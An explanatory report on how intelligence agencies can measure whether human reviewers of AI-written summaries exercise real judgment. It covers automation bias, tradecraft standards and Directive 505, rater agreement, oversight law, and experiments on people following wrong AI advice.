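# Measuring whether human sign-off stays substantive in AI-assisted intelligence analysis

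## Intelligence analysis, AI summaries and the sign-off

Intelligence analysis turns collected information about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups into assessments that officials can use. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and a number of smaller services do this work. Their analysts often work against a deadline, and they increasingly start from summaries written by large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person still approves the finished product before it goes out, but that approval adds very little if the person has read a fluent page and agreed with it without weighing the evidence. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are weighing the evidence has to measure whether they do.

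Officials need an intelligence service because they cannot see most of what they must decide about. In the essay *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin writes that decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to such a service. For example, policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit someone who does. This sensing is called collection, and the sense-making is called analysis. Language models now do part of the analysis.

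### From request to release

An all-source analyst draws on every type of collection: reports from human agents, intercepted communications, satellite imagery, and open sources such as news and social media. A specialist in intercepts knows that material, but the all-source analyst has to decide what it means when an agent's report contradicts it, how far to trust each source, and how confident to be in the conclusion. The result is "finished" intelligence, a written judgment with a stated level of confidence, as opposed to the raw reports it is based on.

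The intelligence cycle is the standard description of how intelligence is produced. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) gives its stages as collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, and notes that US agencies have relied on it for more than 80 years. Many versions begin with a request. For example, an official asks whether a certain government is about to break a ceasefire. Managers turn the question into tasks for collectors, specialists translate the intercepts and interpret the images that come back, and analysts write an assessment, which goes to the official, who usually has another question. Real work is less orderly, and analysts go back to collectors in the middle of a draft.

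The analysis stage contains a smaller chain of its own. Agencies differ in the details, but typically an analyst writes a draft, and analysts in other offices or agencies read it and can ask for changes or register a dissent, a step called coordination. A line manager and one or more senior reviewers review the argument, sourcing and wording with the tradecraft standards in mind. These are the rules for sound analysis that US agencies apply under Intelligence Community Directive 203. Someone with the authority to release the product then sends it out.

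People sign at several of these points. The analyst submits the draft under a name, the coordinating offices record that they concur, the manager approves it, and the releasing officer releases it. Each of these is a sign-off, a recorded act by which an analyst or reviewer takes responsibility for a product and lets it go forward. It is now often a click in a workflow system.

Later signers rely on the first. A manager with six drafts to review will not normally reread the raw reports. She checks that each draft is coherent and assumes that its author has read the sources.

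### What a summary does to the chain

Analysts who work by hand start by reading sources, while those with a summary tool start by typing a question. The tool has then done much of the analysis before they open a source.

In a common design, software first searches the agency's holdings and ranks the results, and only the top-ranked reports or passages go to the model. The model then condenses them, for example turning thirty two-page reports into a paragraph or two. This removes nearly all of the original text, including many of the phrases that indicate how far to trust a report ("a source with indirect access", "translation uncertain"). The model writes a word or word fragment at a time, based on what is probable given the passages and the patterns in its training data. The output is a draft in clean sentences, often with citations and often with a term such as "likely" already in place.

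When a person does these things, they count as analytic decisions. An analyst who sets aside eleven reports because they all repeat one press release knows she did it, and can defend the decision or change her mind. If she reads an AI summary instead, she gets the result without having seen the alternatives.

In an invented case, an army has moved two brigades toward a disputed border, and an official wants to know by five o'clock whether this is the annual exercise or the start of an attack. A search returns 30 reports. Nineteen are press and social-media items, most of them repeating the defense ministry's announcement of the exercise. Six describe satellite images of vehicles in the usual assembly areas, and four are intercepts of routine talk about fuel and food. The last comes from a human source, an army quartermaster, who reports that the brigades have drawn live ammunition and that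 commanders have cancelled all leave for the two weeks after the exercise officially ends.

The summary reads, "Reporting consistently indicates that the deployment is part of a scheduled annual exercise." All six of its citations are genuine and support the sentence. The summary leaves out the quartermaster, though nobody set up the tool to exclude him. Software that summarizes what a set of documents have in common can easily omit the one that disagrees.

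His report is outnumbered 29 to one, but it may be the most useful of them all. The ministry would announce an exercise whether the exercise was real or a cover for an attack, and vehicles would gather in the same places either way, so those 25 reports do little to separate the two possibilities. Live ammunition and cancelled leave do separate them, at least somewhat. Someone can see this difference only by asking what each report would look like if the other explanation were true, not by counting reports.

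The analyst checks that the citations are sound, adjusts a phrase and submits the draft. The coordinating offices raise no objections. The manager sees a clear draft with good footnotes and approves it, assuming, as managers usually do, that the analyst has read the sources. By five o'clock several people have signed the product, and its one false word, "consistently", is still there. The omission of the quartermaster is a material error, meaning an error in a summary that would change a judgment, a confidence level or a decision based on it. Had the analyst known about the quartermaster, they would at least have lowered the stated confidence.

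### Automation bias, its two errors, and the opposite fault

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Panelists at a Washington event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) used the term more loosely, for people's readiness to trust an AI's confident output when an adversary may have poisoned it, according to SCSP's account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Poisoning is a real worry, but the bias can also affect how people treat output that nobody has tampered with, such as the summary of the border reports.

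The bias leads to two types of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. Suppose the summary had wrongly counted two reports as independent confirmation of the exercise, when both traced back to the same military attaché. An analyst who therefore raised the confidence level from moderate to high would have made a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the automated system left it out, as happened when the analyst missed the quartermaster.

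The omission is much harder for a reviewer to catch than a false statement. Anyone can check a false statement against its citation, but to find a missing report the reviewer has to go back to the 30 reports, or to the search that produced them, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A reviewer who verifies every citation could therefore be good at catching commission errors and still miss almost every omission.

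Reviewers can also fail in the other direction, by rejecting automated advice that is correct, which is called algorithm aversion. Suppose an analyst was embarrassed last month by a date the tool invented. This month the tool correctly flags that a ministry has dropped a familiar phrase from its statements on the border. She deletes the line, writes from memory that the ministry's position has not changed, and submits a worse product than the tool's draft. On paper she looks vigilant, and an agency that took every override as proof of independent judgment would reward her for the mistake.

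### How far the agencies have gone by late 2026

AI summary tools are already in use. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes the CIA's OSIRIS platform, which uses language models to summarize large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts question a chatbot about it. Military commands have a tool called ChatDIA. SCSP reports that technical teams paired with the commands can deploy such tools in as little as three months.

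The CIA's plans go much further. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, said in a speech on April 9, 2026 that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), these tools will triage material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and help draft key judgments. Ellis said, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but that is hard to reconcile with helping to draft key judgments. These are the short statements at the head of a product that carry its conclusions, and a busy official may read nothing else. A tool that drafts them is proposing those conclusions to the analyst. If the same tool also compares the draft with the standards, the analyst's own reading is the only check at that stage not done by AI.

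Ellis expects AI coworkers to be on all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

He also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is unclear how much of the work people did. Semafor described the report as written without human involvement, though it hedged that the report "may be" the first of its type. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* repeated Politico's description of the report as fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted", a term that doesn't specify how much people contributed. The kind of report is also uncertain. One attendee's account, Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution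 Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), ties it to the Directorate of Operations, the arm of the CIA that runs human sources. If that is right (no other account confirms it), the document may have been a raw field report rather than finished analysis. The episode shows that the CIA is willing to let a model write a report, but it is poor evidence that finished assessments now go out without anyone reading them.

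The CIA's leadership wants the agency to move quickly. Its director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference on June 30, 2026 that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. He also said, in prepared remarks the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), that "only people can decide which path to follow." No one has publicly specified how much human involvement this requires in practice. President Trump's 2026 memo on AI for the defense and national security agencies urged them to adopt tools quickly from a variety of suppliers but did not directly answer that question, as Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out.

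The NSA intercepts millions of foreign communications. It already automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction, according to The Cipher Brief. In September 2026 the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts do "much faster" what now takes them days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Triage on this scale creates more opportunities for omission errors, because no one reads what the software ranks as irrelevant.

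Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that model output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to ExecutiveGov. He was speaking of compliance with the law, which does not ensure that a summary of intercepts is accurate. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise describes NSA staff giving final approval on whether AI systems follow laws and regulations.

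Grunspan and colleagues, two of whom work on AI and digital strategy at the CIA, expect officers to move from collecting and processing information by hand to overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. If they are right, checking will grow from the last step of an analyst's work into most of it. The methods for checking are still unsettled. Ellis has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI material, and one open question, according to The Cipher Brief, is how to tell a machine's synthesis from a human judgment.

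### Tempo, and what a signature records

Speed is a large part of the case for these tools, but the review chain is slow. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation and approval. The article calls for agencies to redesign those steps without giving up rigor. Everyone in the chain could save the time more easily by reading less, and could do so without being told to. Skimming lets a reviewer finish on time, and if the summaries are mostly good, it will usually do no visible harm.

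In *Judgment Under Tempo* (September 2026), Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, addresses this kind of drift. He argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder to sustain deeper understanding and the restraint to leave a question open. He considers the pressure structural because it comes from what the working environment selects for, whether or not anyone intends it. His remedy is for analysts to choose their posture, meaning the stance they bring to a piece of work, explicitly and before failures appear at scale. He offers a practitioner's argument and no measurements, but his claim that these pressures rarely show up as immediate error matters a great deal for measurement. An agency that waits for a bad product to expose weak review may have an excellent record for a long time while the weakness goes undetected.

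The figures an agency already has are not much help in judging whether sign-off is substantive. The easiest to compute is the approval rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers pass without substantive change. One would expect a rate of 97 percent both from careful review of very good summaries and from nominal oversight, which is sign-off that is formally present but would rarely stop or change a wrong product. Requiring more paperwork would not solve the problem either. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that tradecraft itself, which agencies tightened after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, can become "performative". Reviewers can tick a box labeled "sources reviewed" without reviewing the sources.

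Suppose two analysts receive the same summary of the 30 border reports. One opens every report, finds the quartermaster, learns from his history that he made up two earlier warnings, and concludes that the assessment holds without him. The other is short of time and reads only the summary. Both approve the text unchanged, and for each the workflow system stores a name, a time and the word "approved".

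## Deciding what counts as real judgment

The workflow system kept identical records for the analyst who read all 30 border reports and the analyst who read only the summary. An agency that wants to tell them apart first needs a definition of real judgment that a reviewer can fail to meet. "Exercised judgment" is not usable as a definition, because every reviewer will claim it and no evidence could show otherwise.

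What counts as real judgment matters to the officials who receive the product. Martin notes that they lack the capacity to do the analysis firsthand. They also cannot check the analyst's reading, so they rely on the analyst having done it. If the analyst passes the reading to a model and approves the result without examining it, the officials have in effect delegated to the model, probably without knowing it.

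### Three candidate definitions

An agency could call a review substantive if the finished product meets the tradecraft standards (a product test), if the reviewer took certain steps such as reading the sources and weighing alternatives (a conduct test), or if the reviewer would have stopped or changed the product if the AI had been wrong (a counterfactual test).

A product test is the easiest to adopt. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of Directive 203, already requires each agency to run a program that evaluates products against the standards. A product test also evaluates what the official reads and acts on. But both border analysts approved the same text, so any test that looks only at the text must give them the same mark. A rater who hasn't read the 30 reports also won't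 notice that the quartermaster is missing from the text.

A conduct test gives credit to an analyst who checks carefully and rightly agrees, but not to one who approves without checking. This matters because agreement should be the usual result of good review when the tool is good. An agency that looked for visible changes instead would teach its reviewers to make changes for show. Managers can also teach conduct and, up to a point, observe it.

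The conduct test can pass a poor review and fail a better one. A colleague might open all 30 reports, read the quartermaster's, and set it aside because the other 29 point the other way. He would pass, but if the quartermaster were reliable, he would have signed a wrong assessment after a full day's reading. A specialist who has followed the same army for ten years might go straight to the human-source reporting and skip the 19 press items. She would fail, even though her review was better.

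A counterfactual test, checking whether an analyst would have decided differently if the evidence had been different, is closer to what the official needs. The careful analyst approved the summary because she found that the quartermaster had made up two earlier warnings. If his record had been clean, she would have lowered the stated confidence or rewritten the judgment. The other analyst's signature looks the same as hers, but that analyst read only the summary and would have approved it either way.

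This test has problems too. An analyst who distrusts the tool and rewrites every draft from memory would also have changed a wrong summary, so the definition must also require that the reviewer would have left a correct one alone. "Had the AI been wrong" also covers many kinds of mistakes, and someone who reliably catches false dates may never catch an omission. If a foreign service had forged all 30 reports to agree with one another, no reviewer could have caught the error, and it would be unfair to call the review nominal for missing it.

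The hardest objection is that nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done had the draft been different. An agency can only give reviewers many cases, some containing errors, and check whether their responses change when errors are present. The results describe how a reviewer performs under certain conditions. They cannot establish whether a particular sign-off was a lapse, because a reviewer with an excellent record can still skim one draft. Evidence of how the reviewer conducted that review can help by showing whether it resembled the reviews on which they did well.

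In the border case, the three tests sort four analysts as follows. The "wrong summary" is the version in which the quartermaster is reliable.

| Analyst | Product meets the standards | Took the expected steps | Would have changed a wrong summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 30 reports, looks into the quartermaster's record, approves | Same text, same mark | Yes | Yes |
| Reads only the summary, approves | Same text, same mark | No | No |
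| Reads all 30 reports, dismisses the quartermaster as outnumbered, approves | Same text, same mark | Yes | No |
| Rewrites every AI draft from memory | Varies | No | Yes, but would change a correct one too |

The counterfactual test should define real judgment because it is the only one of the three that identifies both analysts who would have let the error through. Conduct is then supporting evidence and can help explain why a reviewer failed. Meeting the standards is a minimum for any product, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

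### Directive 203 for someone reviewing AI text

The standards still help, because they describe what a reviewer should be looking for. ODNI sets five analytic standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. These rules assume an analyst who builds an argument up from reports. A reviewer who starts with a finished AI draft has to work backward, and the relevant standards translate roughly like this:

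| Standard | What the reviewer of an AI summary has to do | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| All available sources | Compare the summary with everything the search returned, and question the search | The reviewer can name the reports the summary leaves out and say why each omission does or doesn't matter |
| Quality and credibility of sources | Put back caveats about access, translation and track record, and trace repeated claims to their origin | Caveats in the final text that the AI draft lacked, or a note that 19 press items rest largely on one announcement |
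| Uncertainty | Settle on a likelihood and a confidence level from the evidence, then compare them with the model's wording | A recorded estimate with reasons, and an explanation of any gap |
| Evidence kept apart from judgment | Trace each sentence to a report or mark it as an inference | A marked-up draft in which every sentence has a source or a label |
| Analysis of alternatives | Ask what the reports would look like if the rival explanation were true | The reviewer can name the reports that separate the two explanations |

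Each row takes more work than it may seem to. For sourcing, checking the model's citations is not enough, because the requirement to use all available sources also covers reports the model did not cite, and ODNI separately requires products to acknowledge significant contrary information.

ODNI ties terms of likelihood to probability ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. An analyst who writes "likely" is committing to a range, but a model may produce the word because it is common in similar sentences, with no estimate behind it. Likelihood is different from confidence, which describes how well supported the judgment is, and a product that states a confidence level must not put both in one sentence. If the tool writes, "We assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely," a copy editor could see that the sentence breaks this rule, but only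 someone who knows the underlying reports can tell whether high confidence is warranted.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, worked out what two of the standards would require of a generative tool. McMahon, a senior US government analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, uses the example of a surveillance team watching an espionage suspect. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way on a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that condenses this to "drove evasively" has replaced three observations with an interpretation. He would have the tool give the observations, then offer the interpretation separately and cite its basis. The border summary has a similar fault because it presents the defense ministry's claim that the deployment is "part of a scheduled annual exercise" as fact. The reviewer should attribute the claim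 to the ministry.

McMahon also wants the tool to explain why an alternative is weaker than the main judgment. An equivalent check for a reviewer is a short conversation, with the draft closed, about which report is hardest to reconcile with the main judgment and what would have to be true for that report to be right. The careful analyst would talk about the quartermaster, while her colleague would guess or have nothing to say.

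ODNI also requires analysis to arrive while officials can still use it, which limits how much a reviewer can read. It lets agencies apply the standards in a way that suits the production timeline, so the directive does not oblige anyone to read 30 reports before every deadline. That flexibility is sensible, but it also gives a hurried reviewer a plausible excuse for skipping reports. A reviewer who had time for only ten should say so in the product or lower the stated confidence, and an observer can check whether the reviewer did either.

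The remaining tradecraft standards matter less here. Relevance to the customer and good use of visuals are weak evidence of whether a reviewer caught an error. Consistency with earlier judgments is still worth checking, because a model cannot detect a contradiction with last month's assessment if it was not given that assessment.

### What the agencies have added for AI

ODNI does not appear to have revised Directive 203 for AI, which the directive never mentions. A 2022 amendment strengthened the independence of the analytic ombuds, who handles complaints about bias and politicization, and a later amendment requires annual training in the standards. In July 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gave Directive 203 its old title, and a separate list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) still dated it January 2, 2015.

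The supplement is a separate document, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505. It makes intelligence staff responsible and accountable for analysis they derive from AI, and requires them to "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI findings when appropriate. When relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can meet Directive 203 and the companion directive on sourcing. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Recipients should learn, for example from a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

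These provisions give a reviewer a good basis for demanding access to the underlying reports. But a reviewer who never rejects anything still counts as "able to reject". ODNI also requires agencies to audit their AI and test it for unexpected shifts in performance. The directive's policy section has no similar requirement to test the people who review the output.

A newer sourcing standard covers how reports should cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-backed services, according to ExecutiveGov. The opinion article on tradecraft reform in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should also cover data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and it considers Directive 505 only a partial fix. In 2024, McMahon called for an update to Directive 203 to clarify who owns the analysis. Directive 505 addresses his concern about accountability by leaving responsibility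 with staff, but a person can be accountable for an analysis without having done any of it.

### Why compliant text proves little

A draft that weighed an alternative explanation used to be fair evidence that someone had considered it, because writing a convincing paragraph about it took most of the same work. Writing one now takes little effort. McMahon's sample prompt, for example, simply instructs the tool to distinguish between the information in its library, its assumptions and its judgments. The CIA's planned assistants will also compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, so analysts will be able to make a draft meet them in form without returning to the evidence.

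Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drafts get careful thought, and that raters used to find 90 percent of the careful drafts compliant but only 30 percent of the careless ones. A compliant draft then had a 75 percent chance of being a careful one. If a tool raises both compliance rates to 95 percent, that chance falls to 50 percent, the same as for any draft picked at random. The drafts score higher, but raters can no longer use the score to tell whether a person thought carefully.

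Debora Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, makes a related argument in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. She warns that AI-assisted analysis may contain coherent explanations and confident, structured arguments that mimic human reasoning, and that an analyst under time pressure may accept AI content uncritically. She thinks existing tradecraft lacks a method for auditing AI's influence on a judgment. Her remedies include marking AI contributions, disclosing the prompts, and keeping audit logs, but she offers no data. Disclosure alone would not solve the problem she describes, because a label that reads "AI draft, human reviewed" would be equally true of both border analysts.

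Recording more of the analyst's reasoning might help. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that in an ordinary report, the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document". It proposes that analysts use AI tools to record each step, so that the product becomes a searchable and auditable log. This would make the reasoning much easier to reconstruct later. But if the model also writes the log, the log has the same weakness as the draft as evidence of human judgment. An agency learns about the reviewer only from entries that the reviewer had to make personally, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

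Even the model's compliance with tradecraft standards is difficult to verify. An Air Force intelligence unit posed this as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, noting that identical inputs can produce different outputs. Solving this problem would improve the summaries but wouldn't show whether anyone had read them critically.

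### How far raters agree

Trained people also disagree about how well a report meets the standards, a weakness of product tests that predates AI drafting. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2019) after finding no earlier systematic study. Their 15 raters held or were pursuing humanities research degrees and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training and calibration on a detailed scoring guide that ODNI's own evaluators use, each rater scored the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems over four working days. The study used eight of the nine tradecraft standards, omitting the one on changes from earlier analysis because it did not apply.

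The study measured agreement using the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. It can be read as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports; the rest comes from the raters and chance. The study followed a convention that rates values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation |
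|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

When one person scores a report, well over half of the variation in scores has nothing to do with the report. Averaging several raters' scores helps because their quirks partly cancel out. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366 and 15 raters, this gives 0.896, almost exactly the observed figure. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, and found that dropping the standard on visual information raised the reliability of a three-rater average to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters would.

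Several raters complained of "box-ticking", in which a report earned marks for having a feature regardless of its quality. One felt that the guide rewarded "just putting headings and separating information." Another said that a report could score very well without answering the question. The guide's standard on accurate judgments graded whether a judgment was unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, not whether it was accurate. Language models are very good at headings and clear statements, so a guide of this kind will tend to score their reports too highly.

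The raters were not intelligence professionals, and the problems supplied all the information needed to solve them. Marcoci and colleagues see no obvious reason why professionals new to the guide would do much better. They leave open whether senior assessors would, and they expect real reports to be harder to score. People wrote the reports in 2017, so the study cannot show how raters handle AI-written text. The study does give an agency good reason not to let a single manager's score decide whether a product passed. Agreement among raters is only a first requirement, since 15 people can agree on a score when none of them knows about the quartermaster.

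### What the law means by human oversight

Legislators have faced the same problem of definition, mostly outside intelligence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Under Article 14, which mentions automation bias, overseers should be able to disregard or override a system's output. But the article mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and a provider could meet that requirement even if the overseers never caught anything. It has little direct force in intelligence analysis, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

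Under UK data-protection guidance, human involvement in a decision is not meaningful if the person routinely applies the system's recommendation. The reviewer must actively consider the recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it. These rules protect individuals from automated decisions about them, such as the refusal of a loan, and the UK's intelligence services handle personal data under a separate part of the law. An assessment of two brigades would fall outside the guidance, but its reviewer would need authority and competence just as much.

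The October 2024 US framework on AI in national security accompanied NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and a burden on adoption. EPIC objects that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework.

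The 2026 memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and the law. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." Neither provision addresses how well an analyst reviews a summary. The memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, by early September 2026, and required agencies to update their own rules afterward.

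Directive 505's section on risk management takes its minimum practices from NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, both now rescinded. The clause that lets staff review, challenge and reject AI findings cites neither, so their rescission does not remove it. An agency relying on the directive should check its current text against the new policy.

Among these texts, the framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields, has the definition best suited to measurement. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They argue that to intervene, people must understand enough to recognize a problem and have enough control to act on it. Without these, an organization can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot prevent it. They describe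 error detection as one level of effectiveness and "synergy", where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, as a more demanding one. An agency should aim for synergy, but a person who signs off on an AI summary must at least detect errors.

### A working definition

A sign-off reflects substantive review when the reviewer meets four conditions: they are able to find the material errors the role exists to catch, they have time to look for them, they have the authority to act on them, and they have caught such errors in cases where the agency knew the answer.

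Ability means access and knowledge. The reviewer must be able to open the underlying reports, including those the summary left out, and must know the subject well enough to see why live ammunition matters more than a press release. If the system displays only the cited passages, even an expert's review fails this condition. The definition refers to the errors that "the role exists to catch" because several people sign the same product. A line manager who checks argument and wording has not failed by missing the quartermaster if someone else in the chain was responsible for looking for him. If every signer assumes that someone else had that job, no sign-off in the chain covers omissions.

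Whether a reviewer has enough time can be calculated. At two minutes a page, thirty reports of two pages each take two hours to read, so a reviewer who receives the draft at 4:30 for a 5:00 deadline cannot read them all. The agency should not record a full review in that case. It can extend the deadline, add a reviewer, or record that the sign-off covers the citations but not completeness.

Authority means that the reviewer can hold, change or return the product without asking permission or suffering for it afterward. Written rules are weak evidence of this authority. A manager can learn more by finding the last few times a reviewer held a product past its deadline and asking what happened to the reviewer. If nobody can remember a case, reviewers may not have this authority in practice.

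Demonstrated detection puts the counterfactual test into practice. The reviewer finds material errors already known to the testers at a useful rate and acts on them, while leaving most correct summaries alone. The agency has to decide what rate is useful before it sees any results, and the rate should be higher where a mistake would do more harm. The test conditions have to resemble the real job, because a good score on a quiet morning is poor evidence of how the reviewer will perform ten minutes before a deadline. The agency also needs separate results for each type of error, because a reviewer who catches nearly every false citation but almost no omissions has shown substantive review only of citations.

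## What experiments show about reliance on machine advice

An agency has to choose a useful detection rate before it sees its own results, so it helps to know how often people accept wrong advice from a machine. Researchers have mostly measured this by giving people a task, offering advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

The work began in aviation, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the question the title of a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?*

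Military operators have made deadly errors both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Operators had followed an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

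### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to test people on a military task, with a larger and less American sample than in earlier studies. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

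Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After most answers, a "team member" recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

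Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience using it. In the fitted model, the chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants already had these backgrounds before the study, so the results do not show that teaching people about AI would change their behavior in the same way. They are still a reason not to assume that a short introductory course will make analysts more skeptical.

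People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers on AI advice more often. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score.

These figures measure willingness to take advice, which is different from automation bias, because they count switches from a wrong answer on good advice together with switches from a right answer on bad advice. The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five during practice, when guessing between two options would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so taking the AI's is hardly a lapse of judgment.

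### West Point cadets, and what to divide by

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They offered 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points for completing the survey, and 236 did. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

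This time they counted errors. They used only advice from the AI and only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

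The modelled rates are about twice the raw ones because the model includes only trials in which the AI gave wrong advice. The raw cadet rate of 3.9 percent also counts the trials in which the AI was right, roughly half of the 516, when nobody could follow wrong advice. Halving the number of trials in each group gives error rates of 7.8 percent for cadets (20 of 258) and 18.0 percent for civilians (143 of 796), close to the modelled figures. The model uses 870 wrong-advice trials from both groups and adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. Its 95 percent confidence intervals run from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

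The choice of denominator matters even more in an agency, where the tool will be right far more than half the time. If 2 percent of summaries contain a material error and a team misses every one of them, its failure rate is only 2 percent when measured over all summaries, but 100 percent when measured over the summaries that were wrong.

The figure for correct advice needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the count also seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of all rounds carried AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the number counted. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, and the number counted was 1,592. If confirming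 rounds were included, a cadet who kept her correct first answer in one of them would have been counted as rejecting the AI's advice.

If so, the 45 percent does not measure how often people refuse good advice, and the groups could differ in this despite their near-identical figures. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, so the AI would have had fewer cadet mistakes to correct. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

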